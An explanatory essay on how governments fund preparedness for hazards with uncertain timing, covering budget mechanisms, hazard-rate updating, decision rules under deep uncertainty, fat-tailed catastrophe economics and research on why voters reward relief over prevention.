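# How governments budget preparedness for hazards with deeply uncertain arrival dates

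## What is preparedness for a hazard with no known date, and how do states pay for it?

Preparedness is spending before a disaster that reduces the harm the disaster does. It includes stockpiles of medicine, telescopes and satellites that give warning, stronger buildings, and the wages of trained staff. Relief is spending after a disaster on rescue, compensation and rebuilding. The two can overlap, since a town that loses its school in an earthquake will often use the relief money to build a sturdier one. Relief is easier to fund because the disaster has a date, a place and people in visible need. Officials who want preparedness money have to ask for it in years when no disaster has happened, and it has to compete with schools, pensions and roads.

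A request for preparedness money is hardest to defend when nobody knows when the disaster will come. Governments have long worried about four hazards that are almost certain to happen eventually but have no known date: an asteroid strike, a pandemic, an extreme solar storm and a great earthquake. Budget ministries now face a related problem with advanced AI, because experts disagree about when it might cause a catastrophe and whether it will. Its dangers differ from the older hazards in cause, pace and who could pay.

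### A yearly chance instead of a date

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet. Floods are the easiest example because hydrologists have long records of them. In the 1960s the US government built its flood insurance programme around the flood level that a river has a 1 per cent chance of reaching or passing in any one year. People call this the "hundred-year flood" because the gap between such floods averages a hundred years, but many take the phrase to mean that one comes every hundred years. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which gauges rivers, would rather officials quoted the yearly chance, as it explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

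A house on the edge of a 100-year floodplain has a 99 per cent chance of staying dry each year. Its chance of staying dry throughout a 30-year mortgage is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of at least one flood. Over a century, the chance of no flood is still about 37 per cent. A river that flooded last year has the same 1 per cent chance of flooding this year.

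Real records are just as uneven. USGS examined "ten-year floods" in a 98-year record of the Embarras River in Illinois. They came about ten years apart on average, but the gaps ranged from 4 to 28 years. In a thousand-year record, the agency would expect a hundred-year flood about ten times, with some gaps of 15 years or less and others of 150 or more.

The quiet period is the time between one damaging event and the next. If the hazard rate is known and steady, a long quiet period is not evidence that the danger has passed or that an event is "due". But rates can change. Paving over a river basin can make what was a hundred-year flood more frequent, and many seismologists think the chance of a great earthquake rises as strain builds up along a fault.

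### When experts dispute the chance itself

A hazard with an unknown date is manageable if its probability is known, because an insurer can set a premium and an engineer can choose the height of a levee. The estimate need not be exact. On the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90 per cent sure that the flood with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year would crest between 20.6 and 22.85 feet, a range narrow enough for a builder to work with.

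Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities and no single hazard rate is reliable. The research organisation RAND defines the term a little more broadly in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, to cover cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to attach to its parts, or how to value the possible outcomes. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel separate the uncertainties that probabilities can handle from those they cannot, and consider the second kind more important and harder to deal with. They quote the policy analyst Quade, who wrote in 1989 that "stochastic uncertainties are therefore among the least of our worries", meaning ordinary uncertainties such as those of dice or rivers.

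When a hazard has an agreed rate, treasury staff can multiply the yearly chance by the likely damage and compare the result with the cost of protection. If there is no agreed rate, two competent experts may give the same minister figures that differ a hundredfold, and the minister has no neutral way to choose between them. Deciding how much to spend then requires different mathematics.

None of the four hazards falls entirely on one side of this line. Asteroids are the most like river floods, since scientists can count both the asteroids in the sky and the craters left by past impacts. Geologists can dig up traces of old earthquakes. Solar storms are harder to estimate, because scientists have measured them directly for less than two centuries and extreme ones are rare. The record of pandemics is also short, and their rate probably shifts with travel, farming and laboratory work. Advanced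 AI has no earlier catastrophes to count.

### The four hazards

| Hazard | What it does | Warning time | What preparation consists of | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | Blast and fire over a city or region; from the largest objects, worldwide cooling | Years or decades if telescopes have already found the object; otherwise days, hours or none | Survey telescopes; spacecraft that can push an asteroid off course | Governments, mostly through space agencies |
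| Pandemic | Illness and death in most countries at once, with lost work and trade | Weeks to a few months after the first known cases | Disease surveillance, stores of vaccines and masks, spare hospital capacity | Governments, health insurers, hospitals |
| Extreme solar storm | Stray currents in long power lines, which can cause blackouts and damage transformers; satellite and radio failures | One to three days after the eruption, but often under an hour for its true strength | Warning satellites, protective devices, spare transformers, operating drills | Grid and satellite owners, and so their customers; governments for forecasting |
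| Great earthquake | Collapsed buildings, fires, sometimes a tsunami | Seconds to a minute or so from sensors | Building codes, strengthening of old buildings, public drills | Building owners; governments for schools and bridges |

These frequencies are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The world has a pandemic every few decades. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 comes perhaps once every century or few centuries, and a great earthquake on any one dangerous fault once every few centuries. An asteroid big enough to devastate a region hits Earth once every ten thousand years or more.

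Two columns matter most for budgets. The warning time determines how much a government can still buy once it knows the event is coming. It can buy nothing after a fault slips, but it might have time to build a spacecraft before an asteroid arrives, though only if it paid for the telescopes long before. The last column shows whether the government can charge anyone besides taxpayers. It can order the owners of buildings and power grids to protect them, but nobody owns the part of the sky an asteroid comes from, so taxpayers must pay.

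### Permission to spend, and money to spend

Legislatures often vote separately on setting up a programme and on funding it, and the United States distinguishes the two sharply. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) defines an authorisation as a law that establishes an agency or programme and sets out what it may do. An authorisation may name a sum, but it provides no money. An appropriation is the law that lets the agency commit money from the Treasury. Congress may appropriate less than the named sum, or nothing, even where the earlier law authorised "not less than" a certain amount. The agency's legal duties remain in force even then, and it generally cannot use money from its other accounts to carry them out.

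The US Congress can appropriate far less than it authorises, as it did for Project BioShield. Under this programme the government promises to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. In 2013 Congress authorised up to $2.8 billion for it over five years, or about $560 million a year, but appropriated $255 million for the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

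### Five ways of paying

States usually pay for preparedness through annual appropriations, which a legislature must approve each year. The Strategic National Stockpile, the US reserve of medicines and medical equipment for emergencies, is funded this way. ASPR (2026), the preparedness office of the US health department, listed $980 million for it in fiscal year 2025 and $1 billion in 2026.

A late annual vote can disrupt a preparedness programme even if nobody opposes it. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, and by 2023 Congress had passed all its regular spending bills on time for only four fiscal years since 1977, as Saturno and Lynch (2023) note in *The Appropriations Process*. When the bills are late, Congress usually passes a stopgap law, which continues spending at roughly last year's rate and typically forbids agencies to start anything new. The full-year law covering the health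 department for fiscal 2026 took effect only on 3 February 2026, four months into the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the present stopgap runs out on 11 December 2026, with the twelve regular bills still unfinished. An existing stockpile can be maintained for a few months at last year's rate, but a new warning system may have to wait for the full-year law.

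An advance appropriation is money that a legislature approves now for use in later years, so that later legislatures need not approve it again. The Committee for Education Funding's *Federal Budgeting 101* gives the strict American definition, in which the money first becomes available in a year after the one the act covers. Two similar kinds of funding are multi-year money, which an agency may commit over a fixed number of years, and "no-year" money, which stays available until the agency has used it up. ASPR listed $308 million for pandemic influenza in fiscal 2026, of which $280 million was no-year money.

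Project BioShield began with an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion, which Congress set aside in its fiscal 2004 spending act for purchases over ten years. The period was long because drug firms saw little market for treatments that patients might never need, and the government wanted to sign contracts for products up to ten years from delivery. A firm has more reason to believe such a promise when Congress has already set aside the money.

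A dedicated fund goes further by keeping money in a separate account that by law may serve only a stated purpose. Its most reliable source of income is an earmarked levy, a charge on a product, firm or insurance policy whose proceeds are reserved for that purpose. Finland has such a fund for crises in general, including the loss of fuel, food or electricity. Its income comes from a fee charged mainly on electricity use. The *Funding* page of the National Emergency Supply Agency, which manages the fund, lists expected revenue of about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. The balance is about €2 billion, but most of it is goods in emergency stockpiles, so a finance minister short of cash could not simply spend it.

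Finland's fund still depends on parliament, though parliament need not act every year to keep the money coming. Until April 2026 the fee fell mainly on fossil fuels, and it took a new law to move it to electricity and raise it, as the National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) explained in *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply*. The same law moved the agency's running costs, about €25 million a year, onto the ordinary state budget. The fee is small for the people who pay it. The distributor Oulun Energia put the new rate at 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour, up from 0.013, in *The security of supply charge collected with the network service fee* (2026). A household using 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about €4.25, up from 65 cents.

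A mandate is a legal duty on private owners or firms to pay for protection themselves, so the state pays almost nothing. In California, for example, a builder cannot get a permit for a new house unless the design meets the state's earthquake rules, and the buyer covers the extra steel and bracing in the price. Because the cost never appears in the state budget, budget committees cannot cut it, but legislators can weaken the rule and inspectors can fail to enforce it. A mandate also needs an owner with something to protect, so it suits buildings and power lines but does little about asteroids.

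The remaining way is to pay afterwards through a supplemental, which is extra money voted in the middle of a year, usually after an emergency. Saturno and Lynch describe supplementals as a response to urgent and unanticipated needs such as natural disasters and military operations. They move fast because, in recent practice, they have usually skipped the normal drafting session in the appropriations committees. The agency can typically commit the money at once, and it remains available until spent. Legislators often attach supplementals to a stopgap funding bill, as Congress did in 2021 with the Extending Government Funding and Delivering Emergency Assistance Act. Most of the money goes to relief, but some may pay for preparedness for the next event. Where funding follows a cycle of alarm and neglect, this can be the largest sum a preparedness programme ever receives.

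### How a government takes money back

A legislature can pass a law, called a rescission, to cancel money it has already approved. In the United States, the president may ask Congress for a rescission and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. The Rescissions Act of 2025 was the first rescission enacted this way since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

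A disputed variant, the "pocket rescission", skips the consent of Congress. The president sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, calls this illegal in *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* (2025). The White House budget office interprets the same statute as allowing it. In September 2026 President Trump used the method to cancel nearly $1 billion, mostly for services to immigrants, with five days of the fiscal year left, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026). Because the method works only on money that expires, no-year money has some protection from a president, though not from Congress.

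Project BioShield lost its money less dramatically. Later Congresses removed $2.291 billion of the original $5.593 billion, about 40 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service, they rescinded only $25 million and transferred the rest to other accounts: $1.825 billion for developing new countermeasures, $304 million for basic research and $137 million for pandemic influenza. All of these transfers arguably paid for preparedness too, so the case is milder than the 40 per cent figure suggests. Still, much of a ten-year promise to buy finished drugs had become a reserve that Congress could use for related programmes.

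Any of the five ways of paying can produce money in the year after a disaster, when few legislators want to vote against it. The money is harder to secure ten or twenty years later, when the government is new, the budget is tight and there are no recent victims. Which of the five keep producing money through long periods without a disaster?

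## How much should a government spend when nobody knows the date?

Nobody can tell whether a budget that shrinks in quiet years is a mistake or a sensible correction without some estimate of the right budget. If experts agree on the hazard rate, the estimate starts from the expected annual loss, which is the yearly chance of the event multiplied by the loss it would cause. A disaster that would cost $500 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year has an expected annual loss of $5 billion. A programme that would cut the damage by a fifth would save $100 billion if the disaster struck, or an average of $1 billion a year, so the government gains if the programme costs less than $1 billion a year.

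This calculation does not depend on the date of the disaster. Over a century, the government in the example would expect to spend $100 billion and save $100 billion. It also has a 74 per cent chance of spending $30 billion over the next 30 years and avoiding no losses. In year 31 the programme is still worth $1 billion, because the chance of a disaster that year is still 1 per cent. Martin and Pindyck (2015) apply the same idea to a whole economy in *Averting Catastrophes*. In their model, catastrophes arrive at random at a known, constant average rate, and society should always give up the same share of its consumption to prevent them.

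The loss must include deaths as well as wrecked property. Most people would pay far more to avoid a 5 per cent chance of dying than to avoid a 5 per cent cut in their consumption. Martin and Pindyck therefore treat the death of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as the loss of the same share of consumption. The benefit-cost ratios that engineers publish for building codes use similar multiplication.

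### What thirty quiet years should do to a budget

Analysts rarely know a hazard's exact rate, so they infer it from a record that grows longer with every quiet year. They commonly describe their beliefs about the rate with a gamma distribution, a curve with two settings, a and b, which work roughly like a record of a events in b years. The height of the curve at a rate r is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br), and its average is a/b. If the true rate is r, the chance of T years without an event is e^(−rT). Multiplying the curve by that factor produces another gamma curve, with b + T in place of b, so the expected rate after T quiet years is a/(b + T). Each event adds one to a.

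| Record before the quiet period | Expected yearly rate at the start | After 30 quiet years | If an event then happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 events in 1,000 years | 1% | 0.97% | 1.07% |
| 1 event in 100 years | 1% | 0.77% | 1.54% |
| 1 event in 20 years | 5% | 2% | 4% |

The justified budget in the earlier example falls from $1 billion a year to about $770 million after 30 quiet years if the record shows one event in 100 years, a cut of less than 1 per cent a year. If the record shows one event in 20 years, it falls from $5 billion a year to $2 billion over the same period.

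Some cutting is therefore reasonable, but under this formula the expected rate halves only when the quiet period has lasted as long as the record before it. A government that halves a programme after ten quiet years is acting as if its earlier evidence amounted to ten years of observation. That is hard to defend for hazards with centuries of historical or geological evidence. The formula also supports limiting the surge in spending after a disaster. One new event doubles the estimated rate if the record held one event, but raises it by only a tenth if the record held ten.

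Quiet years are also much better evidence about ordinary events than about the worst ones. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that analysts can learn the middle of a distribution of outcomes from experience but can never settle the frequency of the extremes, because no finite record contains enough of them. From thirty years without a pandemic, a health ministry can learn something about ordinary pandemics but almost nothing about one that would kill a tenth of humanity. If analysts initially put the rate of such an event at one in a thousand years, their estimate falls only from 0.1 to 0.097 per cent a year after those 30 years.

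### When the chance rises during the quiet

The gamma calculation assumes that the true rate stays constant, which may not hold for an earthquake fault that is building up strain. Suppose the gaps between great earthquakes on a fault average 200 years and follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them between 150 and 250 years. A century after the last earthquake, the yearly chance of another is about 0.1 per cent. After 200 years it is 1.6 per cent, and after 250 years 3 per cent. An analyst who wrongly assumed a constant rate, and started from one event in 200 years, would have cut the estimate from 0.5 to 0.22 per cent over those 250 quiet years, and a budget based on that estimate would have shrunk as the danger grew.

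A growing technology can have the same effect. A new laboratory technique might have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, with the chance doubling every five years as more people use it. There would be about a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the first 20 years, but by then the yearly chance would be 16 times what it was at the start. Martin and Pindyck assumed a constant rate for climate catastrophe to keep their model manageable, although they think the rate probably rises over time. With advanced AI, forecasters disagree about both how fast the danger is growing and when it might arrive.

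A finance ministry that wants to cut a programme after a quiet spell needs evidence that the causes of the disaster have not changed, because the length of the spell alone does not justify the cut.

### Warning time and building time

Governments can try to save money by waiting for a warning before they build a defence, but this is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to finish building. Suppose a defence takes five years to build. With ten years' warning, the government can spend on detection alone until the warning comes, then start building. With one year's warning, the disaster arrives four years before the defence is ready.

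Of the four hazards, only an asteroid that telescopes have already found is likely to give that much notice. The first covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and by then the virus had spread almost everywhere. Grid operators get enough notice of a solar storm to run their lines more cautiously, but far too little to build a transformer.

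Governments can spend preparedness money on detection, which lengthens the warning, and on finished designs, trained staff and factories on standby, which shorten the time needed to build a response. The smallest budget that makes waiting safe covers detection and anything the government could not buy or train within the warning period.

When a hazard gives no usable warning, a treasury can calculate the cost of delay. Suppose that strengthening a country's bridges has a one-off cost of $15 billion and then provides protection worth $1 billion a year. At 3 per cent interest, postponing the work for a year saves $450 million but gives up $1 billion of protection. Waiting would make sense only if the government expected to learn something in that year that might change the plan.

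Weitzman sees two opposite mistakes in the climate case, both hard to undo. If governments wait, greenhouse gases build up, and their full effect on temperature takes centuries to appear, so a correction comes too late to help much. If governments spend heavily on clean technology and the danger turns out to be mild, they cannot recover the money. He grants that climate change unfolds slowly enough to leave some room for learning, and that an asteroid may too, given a good tracking system.

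Building time also includes the time legislators take to act. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies global threats, told the Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters* that people tend to resist strong steps before a crisis and accept them afterward. In the same article, Weitzman concedes that deep uncertainty may prevent agreement until the danger is plain, when it may be too late. Congress finished the US health department's 2026 funding four months late, so a few weeks' warning of a pandemic may not be enough time to pass even a normal appropriation.

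### When experts cannot agree on a rate

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of the $500 billion disaster at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent. The programme that cuts the loss by a fifth is then worth either $1 billion or $10 million a year. A minister could average the two rates and spend $505 million a year, but almost all of that figure comes from the higher estimate. Analysts have therefore looked for rules that don't depend on a single probability.

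One such rule is minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the choice that would have been best had the true situation been known. Suppose the government can do nothing, run a modest programme for $300 million a year that cuts the loss by a tenth, or run a full programme for $1 billion a year that cuts it by a fifth. Each cell below shows the yearly cost of the programme plus the expected remaining damage, in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

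| Choice | If the rate is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 2% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 50 (0) | 5,000 (200) | 10,000 (1,000) | 1,000 |
| Modest programme | 345 (295) | 4,800 (0) | 9,300 (300) | 300 |
| Full programme | 1,040 (990) | 5,000 (200) | 9,000 (0) | 990 |

Minimax regret selects the modest programme, which is the best choice in only one column but whose total is never far above the lowest. A more cautious rule, based only on each option's worst outcome, selects the full programme, because its worst total, $9 billion, is the lowest of the three.

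The weakness of both rules is that somebody has to decide which futures go into the table. If an adviser adds a column for a 10 per cent rate, the modest programme has a regret of $4.3 billion in that column, and the minimax regret choice changes to the full programme. One extreme scenario can determine the choice without anyone having to say how likely it is. The dispute is then about which scenarios are plausible rather than how probable each one is, which may be easier to settle.

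In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe robust decision making, a more thorough approach that they developed at RAND. In conventional analysis, analysts ask experts to agree on the probabilities before ranking the options, whereas in robust decision making they start with a proposed plan. They run the plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and search the results for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again. A robust plan does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

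The example above shows why this helps. The modest programme is better than doing nothing if the yearly rate is above 0.6 per cent, and the full programme is better than the modest one if the rate is above 1.4 per cent. Experts who cannot agree on a rate might still agree on whether it is above 0.6 per cent, which is all the minister needs from them to decide whether to start.

RAND analysts used an early version of the method to compare four climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They collected 1,611 sets of inputs that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Emissions by the middle of this century differed by as much as a factor of ten across these sets. Combining the tax and subsidy was the robust choice and had the smallest worst-case regret.

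Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still holds that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for such problems. However, the method needs a model that links spending to damage, and for a hazard with no precedent the model may be as doubtful as the probabilities it replaces.

### Plans that wait for a sign

A government that doesn't know when a hazard will arrive may not need to set a budget for the next 50 years. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) propose that planners commit to a few short-term actions and set up a framework for later ones. The planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop working, then map the possible sequences of actions and the points where the government can switch between them. They also choose what to monitor and set triggers,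 which are measurable signs, agreed in advance, that release money or start an action. Dutch planners have adopted the approach in the Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods, and planners on the Thames estuary have used similar ideas.

Planners can decide when to start replacing a sea wall by measuring sea-level rise and estimating construction time, without forecasting the year in which the wall will become inadequate. Suppose a wall copes with one metre of rise, and its replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, the trigger for starting work has to be 80 centimetres, so that the new wall is ready in time. If the rise speeds up to two centimetres a year, the trigger has to come down to 60 centimetres.

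A good trigger gives enough time to act, and it neither misses the danger nor raises false alarms. Rare disasters make poor triggers because the damage is done by the time enough of them have happened to reveal a trend. Planners do better to watch something that changes steadily, such as average sea level, than to count extreme floods. Pathways therefore suit hazards that develop slowly and visibly, and they also work for an asteroid on a known orbit. They are little use against an earthquake, which gives no usable warning in time to act, so a government has to build its defences in advance or do without them.

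### Losses that overwhelm an average

All these calculations use an expected loss, but Weitzman argues that some catastrophes have no reliable expected loss. His argument depends on the shape of the distribution of outcomes. In a normal distribution, the bell curve, extremes become rare quickly. Conte and Kelly (2021) note in a survey of environmental economics that an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average occurs only 0.13 per cent of the time. In a fat-tailed distribution, extremes become rare much more slowly, and the next disaster may be many times worse than the worst on record.

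Weitzman's dismal theorem starts from the idea that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In the formula economists usually use, the value of that dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Analysts also have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for error in that estimate turns a thin-tailed distribution into a fat-tailed one. Far out in the tail, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises exponentially. The exponential rise outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis would have society give up almost anything as insurance.

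Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, which depends on how much society would pay for a small reduction in the chance of its own destruction. Studies suggest that one person's life is worth about 100 times a year's consumption, and for civilisation he tries 1,000 times. With that figure, and a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends life, society should be willing to give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to remove the danger. With 100, the share falls to 33 per cent. Both amounts are finite, but they depend mostly on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

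He does not think this applies equally to every hazard. Where something limits the total damage, as when a loss falls on one part of a country's wealth, the tail matters much less and ordinary analysis is enough, which is the case for most earthquakes. He lists pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" among the dangers with no such limit, but he ranks them all below climate change, partly, he admits, on raw intuition. Asteroids worry him less because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions.

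The best-known reply came from the Yale economist William Nordhaus in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He first objects to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. Under the usual formula, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in ten billion, or far smaller. People do not behave like that, and Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

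He also offers a practical test, in which a planner sets a building code for an earthquake with a 1 per cent yearly chance and concludes that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. The planner repeats the analysis for earthquakes with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the distance barely changes, the planner can safely ignore the rarest events. In the case the dismal theorem describes, the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and no best policy exists.

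To see which case is more common, Nordhaus collected figures on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by 15 per cent or more in 11 per cent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 per cent. The tail was fat, but probably not fat enough for the theorem to apply, since that would require a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe. He concludes that nobody has yet found a "loaded gun", but he would keep watching for one among dangers ranging from financial meltdowns to "robotic enslavement".

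This evidence is weaker than it looks. Martin and Pindyck report that economists in finance and macroeconomics put the same coefficient between 2 and 5, or higher, so 4 is within the usual range. Nordhaus's estimate for the worst collapses implies an even lower threshold, about 3.4, though the estimate depends heavily on Liberia. His data also come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid, so they can't be used to estimate how bad a worldwide collapse would be.

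Another of Nordhaus's points matters more for budgets. The theorem concerns the size of the danger and does not include policy. If nobody can do anything about the very worst asteroids, the harm they would do is no reason to spend more on asteroid defence. A government should ask how much of the risk of catastrophic outcomes its money would remove. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, the published version of his reply, finds no universal rule for when to trust cost-benefit analysis.

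### Several catastrophes and one purse

Martin and Pindyck prove that a government facing several hazards cannot always value them one at a time. Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society pays to prevent it. If only one existed, people would give up 33 per cent of their consumption to avert it. If both existed, they would give up 40 per cent to avert either one, because the other would leave them poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable. They would give up 60 per cent to avert both, which is less than the 80 per cent reached by adding the two separate figures.

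Suppose that averting each one costs 35 per cent of consumption. Taken separately, both pass the usual test, since the benefit of 40 per cent exceeds the cost. But paying to avert the first makes people poorer, so a second payment would reduce their welfare by more. The best policy is to avert only one.

Preventing the largest catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, preventing the largest of three catastrophes would cost a third of consumption, and people would pay up to half. Preventing each of the other two would cost a fifth, and people would pay up to three-eighths. If the government could prevent only one, it should choose the largest, but the best plan is to prevent only the two smaller ones.

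Martin and Pindyck then try the method on seven real dangers, with figures they describe as speculative. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a coefficient of 4, a climate catastrophe joins the list, while bioterrorism and storms drop off. The virus stays on the list under every combination of risk aversion and discounting for which their model has a solution, so a planner who distrusts the exact figures can still rely on that result. They estimate that preventing the virus would cost 2 per cent of consumption, and that society would be willing to pay at least 16 per cent.

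The model also allows for programmes that reduce several dangers at once, such as a policy against nuclear terrorism that also makes bioterrorism less likely. Counting only one of the benefits would undervalue such a programme. Spare hospital capacity is a candidate, since it would help after an earthquake as well as in a pandemic.

These interactions matter when programmes are large or very numerous. Each of the seven in the example would permanently cost between 1 and 4 per cent of consumption every year. The US Strategic National Stockpile costs $1 billion a year, about 0.005 per cent of US consumer spending. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of one project at a time works well enough at that scale. Even if the stockpile's budget were a hundred times larger, it would be only about 0.5 per cent of consumer spending.

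## Why does preparedness money shrink in quiet years?

A long quiet period usually justifies only gradual cuts. In the United States, where researchers have studied the question most closely, preparedness spending was already tiny, and relief spending kept growing. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion a year in property and crop damage. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009) compiled these totals in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. Their explanation, the best known, is that voters reward presidents for relief and ignore preparedness.

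Relief spending rose from $5.00 per American in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. It also rose from 11 cents to 59 cents per dollar of damage, so worse disasters do not explain the whole increase. Spending on preparedness for natural hazards fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person between the same two periods. Most of that fall came after the attacks of September 2001, when officials shifted their attention to terrorism. Counting grants to fire departments raises the 2004 figure to $3.55, but most of those grants were meant for terrorist attacks. Alarm about one danger can evidently draw money away from preparing for another, even if nobody thinks the other has become less likely.

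### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra combined data on votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal spending by programme, and natural disaster damage for 3,141 American counties. They sorted the programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control works and earthquake planning. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending in the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing, so the result can't come simply from some counties always flooding or always voting Republican.

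Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They also tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. If the reason was that voters credited the wrong president for slow projects, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. They also did not reward unusually large projects or spending in the final year before the election. The researchers had no measure of press coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard about the work.

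The most important test found that voters rewarded the president for relief paid directly to individuals, but not for relief spent on shared goods such as debris removal. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can barely show whether voters dislike paying in advance or are indifferent to any spending that they do not receive directly.

The study has other limits. Presidents did not hand out relief at random, and counties received 1.8 per cent more for each additional percentage point they had given the president's party at the last election. The researchers adjusted for past votes but could not rule out every political motive behind the payments. Hurricane Katrina is also an awkward case. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after the storm in 2005, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections, perhaps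 because voters remembered the botched rescue. The results cover only presidents, and a similar analysis of Senate races was too imprecise to be conclusive.

### Where the $15 comes from

Advocates often repeat a figure from the same study, that $1 of preparedness saves $15. Healy and Malhotra derived it by estimating how damage in a county changed with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, adjusting for earlier relief and damage. Spending 1 per cent more was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage.

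Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1 per cent increase cost $6.7 million. That increase reduced damage, which averaged $47 billion per cycle, by 0.105 per cent, or about $49.4 million. The saving was $7.37 per dollar within one cycle. Levees and drains keep working after that, so the estimate also counts savings from later cycles. Assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the one before, and the total comes to about $15.

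The estimate is imprecise, since the statistical error in the 0.105 alone gives a 95 per cent range of roughly $3 to $27. It may also be too high, because damage tends to fall after a bad year whatever the government does, and preparedness money often goes to places that have just had one. The adjustment for earlier damage should remove most of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. The calculation also leaves out lives saved, which pulls the estimate down.

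The $15 is also an average for a very small budget. If the 0.105 held at every level of spending, doubling the budget would cut the return on the next dollar by more than half, because the same percentage improvement would cost twice as much. The researchers similarly argue that governments probably fund the most urgent projects first. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15. Even a $4 return would justify a larger budget than the one Congress approved.

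### What people say they want

One survey suggests that the public would put a much larger share of disaster money into preparedness than the US federal government has. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3 per cent of the total.

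In one experiment, randomly chosen respondents first read that more investment could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness only about $5 million more than respondents who had not read this, who gave $44 million on average. In another experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Support was 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million, and less than 5 points higher when it cost $2 million.

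Living through a disaster made no clear difference to how much people gave to preparedness, whether the researchers relied on respondents' own accounts or on county records of damage and injuries. Patient people gave somewhat more than impatient people.

Bechtel and Mannino tried to explain why the public opposes long-term investment. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, read the same 48 per cent as evidence of support, since it far exceeds what governments spend. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would put relief first. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrust the government also preferred prevention.

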